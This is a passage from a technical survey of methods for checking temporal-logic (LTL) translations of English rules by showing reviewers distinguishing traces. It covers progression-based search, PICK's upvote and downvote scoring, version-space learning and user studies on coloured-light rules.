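The search begins with both original formulas and progresses them together. It tries every trace of one state before any trace of two states, and so on, which is known as breadth-first search. It stops as soon as the end values differ. Roy and Huang illustrate this with a U b and F b:

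| Trace so far | What remains of a U b | What remains of F b | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | a U b | F b | Both would reject, so the search continues |
| {} | false | F b | Both would reject, so the search continues |
| {a} | a U b | F b | The search has already seen this pair and skips it |
| {b} or {a, b} | true | true | The remaining formulas are identical, so the search drops this branch |
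| {} {b} | false | true | The verdicts differ, so the search returns this trace |

The trace is a state where neither a nor b is true, followed by a state where b is true. F b accepts it because b eventually happens, and a U b rejects it because a is not true in the first state. No shorter trace separates the two formulas, because a breadth-first search always finds a shortest distinguishing trace first.

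Short traces help because a person has to read them. Prasad and colleagues report that traces of only two or three states can separate even large LTL formulas of the kind they studied. But the shortest trace can be an odd example. For A and B over finite traces, Roy and Huang's search would return a trace with no states, which A accepts and B rejects. A session with one uneventful state also separates them and is easier to picture.

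Each pair of remaining formulas corresponds to a node of the difference automaton, so progression builds only the part of the automaton that the search reaches. In the worst case, the number of pairs is still doubly exponential. For a U b, the general bound is about 4.3 billion different remainders, but the formula has only three: itself, true and false.

Roy and Huang's software first tries every trace up to a small length (four states when there are three propositions). If none of these separates the formulas, it runs the progression search with a limit of 100,000 pairs. If the search hits the limit, the software reports a failure rather than declaring the formulas equivalent. They also tried building complete automata, and their learner asked the same questions and reached the same formulas in all 100 test runs. The runs took at most 13% longer, because short traces settled most comparisons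 without automata. The intended formulas were small, so these tests give little evidence of how either method would handle very long ones.

### More than two candidates

If a translator offers ten formulas, there are 45 pairs to compare. Prasad and colleagues' tool first groups equivalent formulas, then generates traces on which the formulas in a pair disagree. The published version spends at most about a second on this, because its designers preferred a responsive tool to an ideal trace.

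Danas and colleagues instead look for a trace that distinguishes one candidate from all the others. Their system uses a neural network to translate robot commands into LTL and keeps the ten most likely formulas. The correct formula was among the ten 98–99% of the time but ranked first only 78–80% of the time, so asking the person which of the ten they meant could improve accuracy considerably. They also ran a crowd study of whether people can judge such trajectories.

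To find the trajectories, they used Alloy, a tool that searches for examples satisfying a set of logical constraints. The constraints describe the robot's surroundings, its possible movements and its goal. Alloy turns them into a large Boolean formula and passes it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for variable values that make the formula true. Given two candidate formulas, Alloy searches for a trajectory that satisfies both, then one that satisfies only the first, then one that satisfies only the second.

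They give the example "avoid room 1 until you go to landmark 1". The correct formula is (¬room 1) U landmark 1, and a plausible wrong one is (¬landmark 1) U room 1. Landmark 1 is inside room 1, so every trajectory that satisfies the correct formula also satisfies the wrong one. Showing the user a correct trajectory therefore can't reveal the error. The user has to see and reject a trajectory that satisfies only the wrong formula, such as one where the robot enters the room away from the landmark.

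With ten candidates, the solver might look for a trajectory that satisfies one formula and violates the other nine, but there may not be one. The room example shows that this can happen even with two formulas. Danas and colleagues therefore extended Alloy with soft constraints, which are constraints the solver may break if it has to. They replaced the SAT solver with a MaxSAT solver, which satisfies as many soft constraints as possible. For each candidate, it can then return the trajectory that best separates that candidate from the rest.

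Producing trajectories for ten candidates took 3 to 20 seconds on an 8×8 grid, and 1 to 2 seconds when the model left out individual grid squares and kept only higher-level locations. Times were at the low end of each range when the solver found no trajectory, and at the high end when it found one for every candidate. Danas and colleagues expected real use to be nearer the low end, because many candidates are impossible to satisfy or equivalent to another candidate in the given environment.

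Unlike automata, Alloy can miss a difference between two formulas. *Simulation under Arbitrary Temporal Logic Constraints* (Brunel, Chemouil and colleagues, 2019) explains that an Alloy user must set a maximum size for each kind of object in the model. A difference could still exist outside those bounds.

Brunel and colleagues built a tool for debugging models of systems that lets a user change one event in a trace and see how the trace could continue while still satisfying, or still violating, a given formula. Because φ ∧ ¬ψ is itself a formula, a similar tool could let a reviewer explore variations on a puzzling distinguishing trace. Brunel and colleagues' tool usually took well under a second to work out the possible next events in a hotel key-card example, though they limited traces to ten states.

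### NeuroSTAR

*NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses difference automata to improve a set of translations. The system prompts language models for several candidate LTLf formulas, compiles each one into a deterministic automaton, and then builds two difference automata for each candidate. The first accepts the traces that the candidate accepts and all the others reject. The second accepts the traces that the candidate rejects and at least one other accepts.

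On the message rule, the first automaton would be empty for all three readings, so a tool that looked only for traces unique to one candidate would find none to show reviewers. A accepts every trace that B or C accepts. Every trace that satisfies A either contains an approval, so B accepts it, or contains no messages, so C accepts it. A's second automaton is empty too, although A is not equivalent to either of the others. T1 would still turn up as a trace missing from B, and T2 as one missing from C.

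Difference automata can be large, so NeuroSTAR samples from them. In the main experiments, it listed the accepted traces of up to five states and chose at most five traces that together covered as many of the automaton's arrows as possible.

Language models, not people, judge these traces. One panel decides by majority vote whether a candidate should keep the traces that only it accepts, and another decides the same way whether a candidate should add the traces it is missing. The verdicts and reasons go back to the models that wrote the formulas, which try again. In the experiments, a single model, Kimi K2.5, served as both panels and wrote half of the candidates, so the judges had little independence.

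Saha and colleagues compared NeuroSTAR with giving the same models a few examples and asking for a translation. NeuroSTAR matched the reference formula 1.6 to 5.4 percentage points more often on three of four benchmarks and 0.7 points less often on the fourth. These results suggest that distinguishing traces can help models correct their own translations, but they aren't evidence about human reviewers. For a further test, Saha and colleagues removed 60 ambiguous examples from two of the benchmarks. Some were unclear about whether an instruction like "first go to AP1, then proceed to AP2" forbids an earlier visit to AP2.

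People judged traces only in a separate evaluation on Virginia's driving laws. For each law, two of the researchers looked at a shortest trace that violated the final formula and decided whether it also violated the law. A third researcher settled disagreements. They agreed that it did for 89 of 106 laws. The researchers used these judgments to measure the quality of the finished formulas, not to choose them.

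In the same study, the four initial translations all behaved the same way for 86.7% of short robot instructions, which averaged nine words, but for only 25% of driving laws, which averaged 273 words. The comparison used traces of limited length, so some translations that seemed to agree may differ on longer traces. Still, reviewers are likely to need distinguishing traces more often for longer and more complicated rules.

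### Traces the environment can produce

So far, apart from the robot trajectories, any sequence of states has counted as a trace, including sequences that could never happen. A reviewer might be asked about a taxi that delivers a passenger it never picked up. The reviewer would struggle to answer, and the answer would be of little practical use.

Roy and Huang can restrict the search to an environment, which they model as a finite map of situations and the actions that lead from one to another. The search then tracks the current situation and what remains of each formula. It follows only actions that the environment allows, so any trace it returns is possible in that environment.

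The restriction can make different formulas indistinguishable. If L(E) is the set of traces that an environment E can produce, then φ and ψ are equivalent relative to E when no trace in L(E) satisfies one formula and violates the other:

L(E) ∩ ((L(φ) \ L(ψ)) ∪ (L(ψ) \ L(φ))) = ∅

In Roy and Huang's Taxi benchmark, let p mean that the passenger is in the taxi and g that the passenger has been delivered. F g requires a delivery, while F(p ∧ F g) requires the passenger to be in the taxi at some point and a delivery then or later. If any trace is allowed, the one-state trace {g} satisfies F g but not F(p ∧ F g). In the Taxi environment, a delivery always requires an earlier pickup, so the formulas agree on every trace the environment can produce.

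Formulas that differ in general often agree on every trace an environment can produce. When Roy and Huang's method compared its leading formula with all its rivals, it discarded about 300 rivals per run as equivalent in the environments, compared with 12 to 20 over unrestricted traces, without asking any questions. Discarding rivals this way is safe only if the search covers everything the environment can do. If a program only samples possible traces and finds no disagreement, the formulas may still differ.

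Formulas that are equivalent in one environment can stop being equivalent when the environment changes. Suppose an email program makes the user approve each message immediately before the agent sends it. T2 is then impossible, so A and C agree on every session and the search would treat them as interchangeable. If the developers later add a button that approves all messages in a session, T2 becomes possible and A and C disagree on it, but no reviewer will have been asked to choose between them.

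## Which traces should the reviewer see, and how do the answers select a formula?

T1 and T2 separate the three readings of the message rule, so a reviewer who labels both can choose a formula without ever reading one. In T1 nothing ever happens, and in T2 the user approves once and the agent then sends two messages. The reviewer can answer in four ways:

| Label for T1 | Label for T2 | Reading that agrees with both labels |
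|---|---|---|
| accept | accept | A |
| accept | reject | C |
| reject | accept | B |
| reject | reject | none |

The last row shows how labels can reveal a missing reading. A reviewer who rejects both traces may have made a mistake, or may want a rule that the translator never offered. For example, they may want the user to approve at some point and to give a fresh approval before each further message, which is B ∧ C and rejects both traces. A reviewer choosing from a list of three formulas might have settled for the closest one.

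The other rows are less conclusive than they look. Accepting both traces eliminates B and C, but it selects A only because no other candidates were included. A formula that requires the approval to come strictly before the first message would also accept both traces. One wrong label also leaves the reviewer with the wrong formula or none. A practical tool therefore needs a policy for collecting more labels and deciding when to trust them.

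### How PICK keeps score

Prasad and colleagues built such a tool and named it PICK, for "Pairwise Iterative-Choice Knockout". It works for LTL, for access-control policies and for regular expressions, which are patterns that match text. A session goes as follows:

1. The user describes the rule in English, and PICK obtains several candidate formulas from a language model. About four is a good default.
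2. PICK groups equivalent candidates and treats each group as one. It keeps the different ways of writing the formula, so the user can choose the clearest at the end.
3. PICK shows two traces at a time, chosen to separate the remaining candidates. The user accepts or rejects each trace, or answers "unsure".
4. PICK checks each label against every candidate, not only the ones that produced the trace, and updates their scores.
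5. PICK removes any candidate that has two downvotes, and returns to step 3 if it still needs more labels.

The method can only select a formula that is on the list, so the candidates need to cover the likely misunderstandings. To generate candidates, developers can ask several language models, ask one model several times, or alter a formula mechanically. *Eventually, Understanding*, a talk by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, describes a more targeted option called semantic mutation, which rewrites a correct formula into the one that a person with a known misconception would have written. For example, someone who believes that U makes its first condition false when its second becomes true would write G(on U dest) where they needed G(on U (¬on ∧ dest)).

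The "weak U" misconception would turn reading A of the message rule into reading B. No misreading of U would produce reading C, so a language model or a person would have to propose it.

When the user accepts a trace, PICK upvotes every candidate that accepts it and downvotes every candidate that rejects it. When the user rejects a trace, PICK downvotes every candidate that accepts it but gives no upvotes to those that reject it. Prasad and colleagues wanted to prevent a candidate from winning merely because the user had rejected all the others. For example, a self-contradictory formula rejects every trace, so if agreeing with a rejection earned an upvote, it could win when the user rejected every trace shown.

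Suppose a reviewer has reading C in mind. After T1 and T2, they see T3 and T4. In T3, the user approves before each of two messages. In T4, the user approves once and the agent sends two messages, with a state between them in which nothing happens.

| Trace and label | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1: {} forever; accept | 1 up, 0 down | 0 up, 1 down | 1 up, 0 down |
| T2: {approve} {send} {send}, then {} forever; reject | 1 up, 1 down | 0 up, 2 down: removed | 1 up, 0 down |
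| T3: {approve} {send} {approve} {send}, then {} forever; accept | 2 up, 1 down | removed | 2 up, 0 down |
| T4: {approve} {send} {} {send}, then {} forever; reject | 2 up, 2 down: removed | removed | 2 up, 0 down |

The second pair follows PICK's approach when one formula accepts every trace the other accepts and more, as A does relative to C. PICK can then show one trace that both formulas accept and one that only the broader formula accepts. If each formula accepts traces that the other rejects, as with B and C, PICK can show one trace that only the first accepts and one that only the second accepts.

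By default, the last remaining candidate needs at least one upvote, so PICK would now select C. Prasad and colleagues required four upvotes in the user studies, so this reviewer would have had to accept two more traces. PICK gets the extra votes by showing traces that the remaining candidate accepts alongside traces that it rejects. A cautious user can keep voting on such traces even after PICK has selected a formula.

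An "unsure" answer marks the trace as seen without affecting any score, and the user can return to it later. This suits a reviewer who has never considered whether an idle session breaks the rule and would otherwise have to guess. PICK also shows all labels so far and lets the user change them. It keeps scoring removed candidates, so a corrected label can bring one back.

A session can end in three ways. One candidate may receive enough upvotes, the user may eliminate every candidate, or the user's labels may contradict one another in a way that keeps the scores from producing either result.

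If no candidate is left, the user may have mislabelled a trace, the language model may have produced only wrong formulas, or the user may not have a consistent rule in mind. In each case, accepting the model's first answer would have been risky. The reviewer who rejects T1 and T2 would still have candidates left, because those labels give A two downvotes but B and C only one each. PICK would then show more traces before stopping.

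The user can then reword the description without losing their work. PICK automatically applies the old labels to the new candidates and also sends the labels to the language model as guidance. Prasad and colleagues found this very valuable when they used the tool themselves, and say that working without it can be extremely frustrating.

The number of labels needed does not necessarily grow in proportion to the number of candidates, because each label counts for or against every candidate. In the LTL user study, participants who reached the correct formula needed a median of 8 labels with three candidates, 16 with seven, and 14 with nine. These counts include the labels needed to reach four upvotes, so a session with the default setting could be shorter.

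### Allowing for wrong labels

When a reviewer mislabels a trace, PICK always records a downvote against the correct formula, because the reviewer has either rejected a trace that the formula accepts or accepted one that it rejects. The number of downvotes needed to remove a candidate therefore determines how many mistakes a reviewer can make without losing the formula they want.

Suppose each label is right with probability 0.8 and errors are independent. If one downvote is enough to remove a candidate, the correct formula is kept after five traces only if all five labels are right, which has probability 0.8⁵, or 33%. If removal takes two downvotes, the correct formula is also kept when one label is wrong, which raises the probability to 0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or 74%.

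| Chance that each label is right | Number of traces | Correct formula survives if one downvote removes it | Correct formula survives if two downvotes remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 33% | 74% |
| 80% | 14 | 4% | 20% |
| 95% | 5 | 77% | 98% |
| 95% | 14 | 49% | 85% |

These accuracy rates are hypothetical. The rows with 14 traces show that asking more questions can make the outcome worse if the threshold stays the same. The calculation leaves out the chance to correct a label, but real errors are also unlikely to be independent. A reviewer who misunderstands how the interface draws a repeating segment will probably misjudge every trace where it matters, so two downvotes will come almost as quickly as one.

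Prasad and colleagues originally removed candidates after one downvote. In pilot studies with regular expressions, a large share of participants eliminated every candidate. That share fell by an average of 27% when the threshold rose to two downvotes, with a range from 4% to 52% across problems and conditions. The higher threshold may not explain the whole drop, because the pilots had only ten participants at a time and the researchers revised the instructions, problems and software between rounds. Still, the calculation predicts a change in this direction.

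A higher threshold also makes wrong formulas harder to remove, so the reviewer has to label more traces. Some pairs of formulas have too few distinguishing traces to reach the threshold. Over finite traces, for example, G F red and F G red both require the red light to be on in the last state, and they differ only on the trace with no states, so neither formula could get two downvotes for disagreeing with the other. In such cases, PICK lowers the threshold to the number of distinguishing traces available. A single label can then decide between two formulas, even if that label is a mistake.

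### Learning a formula without a list of candidates

Roy and Huang remove the need for a translator to suggest the right formula. Their software considers every LTLf formula up to a chosen size and depth of nested temporal operators. The size is the number of operators and propositions, with a negated proposition counted as one, so G(p → F ¬q) has size 5. The formulas in this class that agree with every label given so far form the version space. For a set of labelled traces S and a class of formulas H, it is:

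V(S) = {φ in H : for every trace in S, φ accepts it exactly when its label is "accept"}

In the experiments, the learner usually begins with ten random traces, which the teacher labels. It lists the formulas that agree with those labels and takes a smallest one as its leading formula. Then it compares the leading formula with a rival from the version space:

- If some trace distinguishes them, the teacher labels it. The learner deletes every formula that disagrees with the label, and if that includes the leading formula, the rival takes its place.
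- If no trace distinguishes them, the learner discards the rival without asking anything.

The process ends when the learner can't distinguish the leading formula from any remaining rival. If the class contains the intended formula and all the labels are right, the result is equivalent to the intended formula.

The number of questions is also limited. Equivalent formulas always receive the same verdict, so we count them as one. Each question eliminates at least one formula and never the intended one, so if the class has N inequivalent formulas, the learner asks at most N − 1 questions after the initial sample. For A, B and C the limit is two, which matches the two questions T1 and T2. For a large class the limit is far too high to be a useful estimate, because one label can eliminate thousands of formulas.

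Roy and Huang tested the learner on 36 target formulas. A program replaced the human teacher and labeled each trace by evaluating the target formula, so it never made a mistake. The learner needed an average of 16.2 labels over free traces, in which any sequence of states can occur, and 12.5 in environments such as the Taxi benchmark. These figures include the initial sample, so the learner chose only 6.2 and 2.5 of the traces itself. The average over free traces rose from 10.6 labels for formulas of size 2 to 20.9 for formulas of size 7, for which the software generated as many as 5.1 million formulas.

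The learner can also ask the teacher a question in words, such as whether something required is missing. Using correct answers to narrow the search reduced the averages to 14.6 and 10.5 labels, but wrong answers can make the learner miss the target.

The results above use the exhaustive stopping rule, under which the learner continues until it has dealt with every rival. Roy and Huang compared this with a top-3 rule, under which the learner checks only the three highest-ranked rivals and stops if none of them leads to a question. The table gives the number of successful runs and, in brackets, the average number of labels.

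| Rivals the learner tries first | Free traces, top-3 | Free traces, exhaustive | Environments, top-3 | Environments, exhaustive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest formulas | 92 of 100 (15.5) | 100 of 100 (16.2) | 40 of 80 (8.7) | 80 of 80 (12.5) |
| Most similar in behaviour | 64 of 100 (13.5) | 100 of 100 (15.9) | 40 of 80 (8.6) | 80 of 80 (12.2) |
| Least similar in behaviour | 100 of 100 (16.1) | 100 of 100 (16.1) | 41 of 80 (9.5) | 80 of 80 (12.5) |
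| Those whose trace splits the version space most evenly | 100 of 100 (15.7) | 100 of 100 (15.7) | 64 of 80 (10.6) | 80 of 80 (12.4) |

Every failure happened because none of the three rivals led to a question, although others further down the list would have. Trying the most similar rivals first worked especially badly over free traces, because the formulas most similar to the leading one are often the same formula written differently. Indistinguishable rivals are even more common in environments, so they can easily fill a short list.

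The exhaustive rule is clearly better if there is enough computer time to run it. Comparing a formula with an equivalent rival takes none of the teacher's time, and the extra questions averaged fewer than four per run. Under the exhaustive rule, the order of rivals changed the average number of labels by at most 3%.

It is much less clear that people could match the simulated teacher. The learner deletes a formula after one disagreement, so a single wrong label permanently removes the intended formula. With 16 labels, a teacher who was right 99% of the time would have about a 15% chance of at least one mistake. A learner could instead count disagreements, as PICK does, but it would need more labels and have to keep more formulas. Roy and Huang leave human users and wrong labels to future work. They also assume the size of the intended formula is roughly known in advance, since each search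 covered formulas up to one size larger than the target.

A reviewer checking a translation would probably find it more practical to start with a short list of candidate formulas and search a wider class only if every candidate fails. With three candidates, the reviewer can skip the ten random traces and go directly to traces on which the candidates disagree.

### Informative traces and readable traces

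If reviewers never made mistakes, the best trace would usually be one that about half of the candidates accept, because either label would then eliminate about half of them. But such a trace may be hard to judge. If reviewers make more mistakes on it, they may learn less from it than from a clear trace that eliminates fewer candidates.

For this reason, Prasad and colleagues chose not to guarantee the most informative question. Their example is a pattern for dates. The string 10-10-2012 may separate the candidate patterns perfectly, but it doesn't show whether the day or the month comes first. The string 22-04-2012 may separate fewer of them, but it clearly puts the day first. PICK therefore also shows examples suggested by the language model, which can be more meaningful than those found by comparing formulas. The user can also edit an example if it brings a more interesting case to mind.

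PICK shows traces in pairs because of psychological research on contrasting cases, which are similar examples that differ in some important feature. Seeing them side by side is supposed to help people notice the feature. T3 and T4 are a good example:

- **T3:** {approve} {send} {approve} {send}
- **T4:** {approve} {send} {} {send}

The two traces differ only in the second approval, so the reviewer can see what they have to decide. On its own, T3 can't help the reviewer choose between the readings, because A, B and C all accept it. A program that selected each trace purely for the information in its label would never show it. But PICK selects traces by which formulas accept them, so two of its traces may differ in several respects.

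The evidence for showing examples side by side is weaker than one would expect from the theory. In *Applying Cognitive Principles to Model-Finding Output*, Dyer, Nelson and colleagues (2022) recruited 848 people online to work out the hidden rules behind sets of diagrams. One set showed imaginary creatures singing and eating, and one rule was that exactly two must be eating. Some participants saw only valid diagrams, one, three or six at a time, while others also saw diagrams labelled as invalid. All participants then judged whether new diagrams were valid.

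Showing several valid diagrams at once had no clear effect. Including invalid ones seemed to help, even when participants saw the diagrams one at a time. Participants who could press a button to turn an invalid diagram into a similar valid one did worse than others on the two simpler sets of rules but much better on the most complex set. That last result is tentative, because the overall differences between displays were not statistically significant for that set. The task was also the reverse of a reviewer's. Dyer and colleagues told participants which diagrams were valid and asked them to infer the rules, whereas a reviewer should already know the rule and supplies the labels.

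Small examples can mislead people as well. In *User Studies of Principled Model Finder Output* (2017), Danas, Nelson and colleagues studied students debugging an Alloy model of a memory-management program. The program failed to free unused memory when objects referred to one another in a cycle, and the students had to write a constraint that excluded all cycles. One group of 35 saw only minimal counterexamples, which contain no unnecessary facts. Another group of 25 saw maximal ones, which contain as many facts as possible.

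These examples frustrated many students so much that 28 in the minimal group and 10 in the maximal group went back to Alloy's ordinary output. Of the seven who persisted with minimal examples, three excluded all cycles and three excluded only objects that referred to themselves, the special case that the minimal examples had emphasized. Only two of the 15 who persisted with maximal examples excluded all cycles, and five excluded only self-references. The first maximal example also contained longer cycles, but the self-references were more prominent in the diagram.

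Too few students persisted for the study to establish which kind of example is better. It also doesn't show that short traces are hard to label, because the students had to repair a specification, not judge a behaviour. In related online studies reported in *User Evaluation Framework for Model Finding Research*, minimal counterexamples helped in some cases and did harm in others. These results are still evidence against assuming that the smallest example is the easiest to understand.

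The shortest trace that distinguishes temporal logic formulas can be an unusual sequence of events. A slightly longer trace that separates the same formulas through an ordinary sequence is probably a better choice, ideally shown next to a trace that differs from it by one event. No study cited here compares these ways of choosing traces for reviewers of LTL formulas.

### When a finite set of examples can determine a formula

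A reviewer can label only finitely many traces, however well a tool chooses them. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (ten Cate, Fisman and colleagues, 2026) examines when finitely many labelled traces are enough to identify a formula. A set of labelled traces uniquely characterises a formula, relative to a class of formulas, if every formula in the class that agrees with all the labels is equivalent to that formula.

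For example, the formula red ∧ X red requires the red light to be on in the first two states. Three labels characterise it among formulas that use only X and ∧: accept {red} {red}, reject {} {red}, and reject {red} {}. If the class also allows ∨ and a proposition *blue*, these labels are no longer enough. The formula (red ∧ X red) ∨ blue agrees with all three labels, because the blue light is off in all three traces.

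For most classes, no finite set of finite traces is enough for every formula. ten Cate and colleagues classify the classes that one can obtain by choosing which operators to allow. With at least two propositions and at least one temporal operator, finite characterisation is impossible for:

- any class that allows U;
- any class that allows all the Boolean connectives;
- any class that allows both ∧ and ∨;
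- some much smaller classes, including the one with only F and ∧.

No finite set of labelled traces can single out reading A of the message rule. Suppose a reviewer labels traces according to A, and the longest has n states. A formula that applies A to sessions of at most n states and accepts every longer session agrees with all the labels but isn't equivalent to A. It can be written in LTLf as A ∨ Xⁿ true, where Xⁿ means n copies of X and the second part holds only if the trace has more than n states. Labelling longer traces eliminates this formula but not the corresponding one with a larger n.

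Lassos help with some classes, such as formulas that use only X, ∧ and ∨, but not with LTL in general.

The methods in this section avoid the problem by limiting the class of formulas. With only N inequivalent candidates, N − 1 traces are always enough to distinguish one formula from the rest, because each rival needs at most one. The bizarre formula above does no harm if it is not among the candidates. These methods show only that the selected formula is the best of those considered, so the choice of candidates matters a great deal.

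A preference for some formulas over others can also help. Ten Cate and colleagues describe a learner for full LTL over finite traces that goes through the formulas in a fixed order and chooses the first one that fits the labelled traces. They show that for every formula, some finite set of labelled traces makes the learner choose that formula and keep it, whatever further correct labels it receives. Other formulas may still fit those labels, but the learner doesn't choose them because they come later in the order.

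Labels can achieve more if each one covers a whole family of traces. ten Cate and colleagues call these families schematic examples. A schematic example is a pattern that may repeat some parts any number of times, and accepting or rejecting it means accepting or rejecting every trace that fits. Three patterns are enough to characterise reading A among all LTLf formulas over *approve* and *send*:

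| Pattern | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither event ever happens | accept | reject |
| Neither event happens for a while, then the user approves, then anything may happen | accept | accept |
| Neither event happens for a while, then the agent sends without approval, then anything may happen | reject | reject |

Every finite session fits exactly one of the patterns, so the three labels cover every case. Reading B differs only in the first label. A reviewer who intends reading C could not label the second pattern, because it includes some sessions they would accept and others they would reject.

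These patterns are harder to label than concrete traces. To accept the second pattern, the reviewer must realise that "anything may happen" includes fifty messages after a single approval. A reviewer could overlook that as easily as in a prose paraphrase, whereas T2 shows two messages and one approval.

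## Do traces make reviewers of temporal logic more accurate?

People who can't read LTL can often pick out a correct formula by labelling traces. In the main experiment on this, Prasad and colleagues found that crowdworkers using PICK chose a correct formula 56% of the time. In two earlier studies, people trained in LTL wrote formulas for the same rules and got about 44% right. The 12-point gap doesn't measure how much traces help a reviewer, because the crowdworkers chose from a list that always contained a correct formula, while the trained participants had to write their own.

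### PICK's study of coloured lights

The rules concerned an instrument panel with red, green and blue lights:

| Problem | Rule | Correct formula | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedOnce | Red is on in exactly one state, which need not be the first | ¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red) | 9 |
| RedOnOff | Red is on for zero or more states, then goes off and stays off | (red U ¬red) ∧ G(¬red → G ¬red) | 7 |
| RedBlue | Whenever red is on, blue is on then or later | G(red → F blue) | 3 |

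Prasad and colleagues took the rules, with minor wording changes, from Greenman and colleagues' 2022 and 2024 studies. The candidates were formulas that participants in those studies had written, so the wrong ones were real mistakes by people with some training. One wrong candidate for RedOnce was F red → G ¬red. If red ever comes on, this formula requires red never to come on, so it accepts only traces in which red stays off throughout.

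Fifty people recruited through Prolific, an online crowdwork site, attempted all three problems, giving 150 outcomes. They needed programming experience and some familiarity with Boolean logic, but did not need to know LTL. A tutorial explained what it meant for a trace to fit a description, and participants practised on three or four examples with feedback. They could continue regardless of how they did on these. The study took about half an hour and paid five dollars.

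The researchers used much the same procedure in their studies of regular expressions and access-control policies. After the pilots, they recruited 50 new people for each condition of the main study. Participants in the LTL study answered questions about their experience with LTL only at the end, so that these questions would not influence their other answers.

Participants in the LTL study read the English rule and labelled pictures of traces, without seeing the formulas. In each picture, an arrow pointed back to the start of the repeating segment. The researchers used pictures partly to discourage people from pasting the traces into a language model. An outcome counted as accurate only if PICK selected the correct formula, and a formula needed four upvotes to be selected.

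The RedOnce problem shows how labels can replace knowledge of the symbols. In these traces, the last state repeats forever:

| Trace | Correct formula | F(red ∧ X G ¬red) | G(red → X G ¬red) |
|---|---|---|---|
| {} {red} {} | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| {red} {red} {} | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| {} | rejects | rejects | accepts |

The formula in the third column is a mistake that experts made in the 2024 study. It allows earlier red states. The formula in the fourth column requires red to be on at most once, so it allows red never to come on. A participant can label all three traces by counting the red states, whereas someone writing the formula has to combine operators to rule out both a second red state and the absence of red.

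### Results by problem

Across the three problems, the crowdworkers reached the correct formula in 84 of 150 cases (56.0%). The trained participants wrote a correct formula in 104 of 240 cases (43.3%) in the 2022 study and 59 of 134 (44.0%) in the 2024 study.

Prasad and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether novices could perform nearly as well as trained participants. An ordinary significance test can't establish this, because a small study may fail to detect a large difference. They therefore also used a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the data rule out the novices being worse by more than a chosen margin. They set the margin at 10 percentage points, which they call a pragmatic threshold. Novices could pass this test and still be worse by less than 10 points.

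| Problem | Compared with 2022 participants | Compared with 2024 participants | Median labels when the outcome was correct | Median labels for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedOnce | Crowdworkers did better | Crowdworkers did better | 14 | 13 |
| RedOnOff | No significant difference; non-inferior | No significant difference; non-inferiority inconclusive | 16 | 10 |
| RedBlue | No significant difference; non-inferiority inconclusive | No significant difference; non-inferiority inconclusive | 8 | 8 |

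In the pooled data, the crowdworkers passed the non-inferiority test against both groups (p < 0.001). This is strong evidence that they were not more than 10 points worse, but much weaker evidence that they were better. Treating every answer as independent gives a 95% confidence interval for their lead of about 3 to 23 points over the 2022 participants, and just above 0 to about 24 points over the 2024 participants. These intervals are probably too narrow because each crowdworker gave three answers.

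RedOnce could account for the crowdworkers' whole lead. The odds ratio on this problem was 6.3, so if the trained participants got between 10% and 50% of their RedOnce formulas right, the crowdworkers led by 31 to 43 percentage points there. A third of the crowdworkers' answers were on RedOnce, so it would contribute roughly 10 to 14 points to the pooled lead, which was 12 to 13 points. The two groups probably did about equally well on the other two problems combined.

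The trained participants may even have done better on RedBlue. One of the two comparisons on that problem was close to significance (p = 0.07). If the crowdworkers had been ahead by that much, they would almost certainly have passed the non-inferiority test, but they did not pass it in either comparison. The difference must therefore have favoured the trained participants.

Labelling may help most with rules that are harder to write than to judge, which would explain this pattern. It is easy to count red states but hard to write "exactly one" in LTL. RedBlue has a short formula with a familiar structure, so people with training need less help. Prasad and colleagues did not test this explanation, and three problems are too few to establish it.

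RedBlue may also be difficult for labellers because its two wrong candidates accept every trace that the correct formula accepts. The first, red → F blue, checks only the first state. The second, G(X red → (X blue ∨ F blue)), never checks a red light in the first state, and it lets a blue light just before a red one satisfy the rule. Traces that the correct formula accepts can never eliminate either candidate, so participants have to notice violations such as {blue} {red} {}, where blue comes on too early. Siu and colleagues found that people were worse at recognising faulty specifications than valid ones, and a similar bias towards acceptance would hurt participants on RedBlue.

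The drawing of a lasso could cause the opposite mistake. Suppose it shows a blue state followed by a red state, with an arrow back to the blue one. This trace satisfies RedBlue because blue returns after every red state. A participant who overlooks the arrow will see no blue state after the red one and reject the trace.

### Labelling traces and writing formulas

Someone who needs a formula could ask a person who knows LTL to write it, or ask a language model for several candidates and have someone who doesn't know LTL label traces to choose among them. The comparison with trained participants suggests that the second approach can work about as well on short rules, and sometimes better, if the candidates include a correct formula.

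A reviewer faces a different choice, because the translator has already produced at least one formula. Instead of labelling traces, the reviewer could read the formula or a back-translation, and the trained participants did neither. Selecting a correct answer is usually easier than producing one. Someone picking a candidate at random would be right a third of the time on RedBlue, a seventh on RedOnOff and a ninth on RedOnce, or about 20% on average, while someone writing a formula at random would almost never be right.

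The choice of problems may also have favoured the crowdworkers. Across the 2022 study, students wrote correct formulas for 53% of the English rules and researchers for 72%. Both figures are well above the 43.3% for these three problems, so the problems were probably harder than average to write. They suited the aim of Prasad and colleagues, who wanted situations where even trained people make mistakes. But a rule that is hard to express in LTL may still be easy to judge from traces, so we should expect a smaller advantage on a more typical set of rules.

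The participants differed as well as the tasks. One group was paid crowdworkers with programming experience, and the others were students and researchers in studies of LTL misconceptions. The crowdworker study didn't randomly assign some participants to read the candidates in English instead of labeling traces, so it can't show whether traces work better than prose. A crowdworker who doesn't know LTL could read "red comes on at some point and is never on again after that, though it may have come on before" and notice that this allows red to come on twice. We don't know whether more of them would have found the correct formula from English than from traces.

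In the LTL study, the correct formula was always on the list, which a translator can't guarantee. If a translator included it in only 90% of its lists, and reviewers then found it 56% of the time, they would finish with the right formula about half the time. When the correct formula was missing, reviewers might sometimes correctly reject all the candidates, but the study included no problems where that was the right answer.

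The study also measured whether people could apply a rule that someone else had stated clearly. Prasad and colleagues left out badly worded descriptions, partly because there would be no agreed way to score the results. With the message rule, a reviewer who rejects an idle session may actually prefer reading B. In the lights study, a label that disagreed with the official formula was an error. For example, someone who overlooks the word "zero" in RedOnOff will reject a trace in which red never comes on, although the rule allows it. The person who wrote the rule would be less likely to make this mistake, but they might have no firm opinion about the unusual cases that separate the candidates.

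### What a 44% failure rate implies

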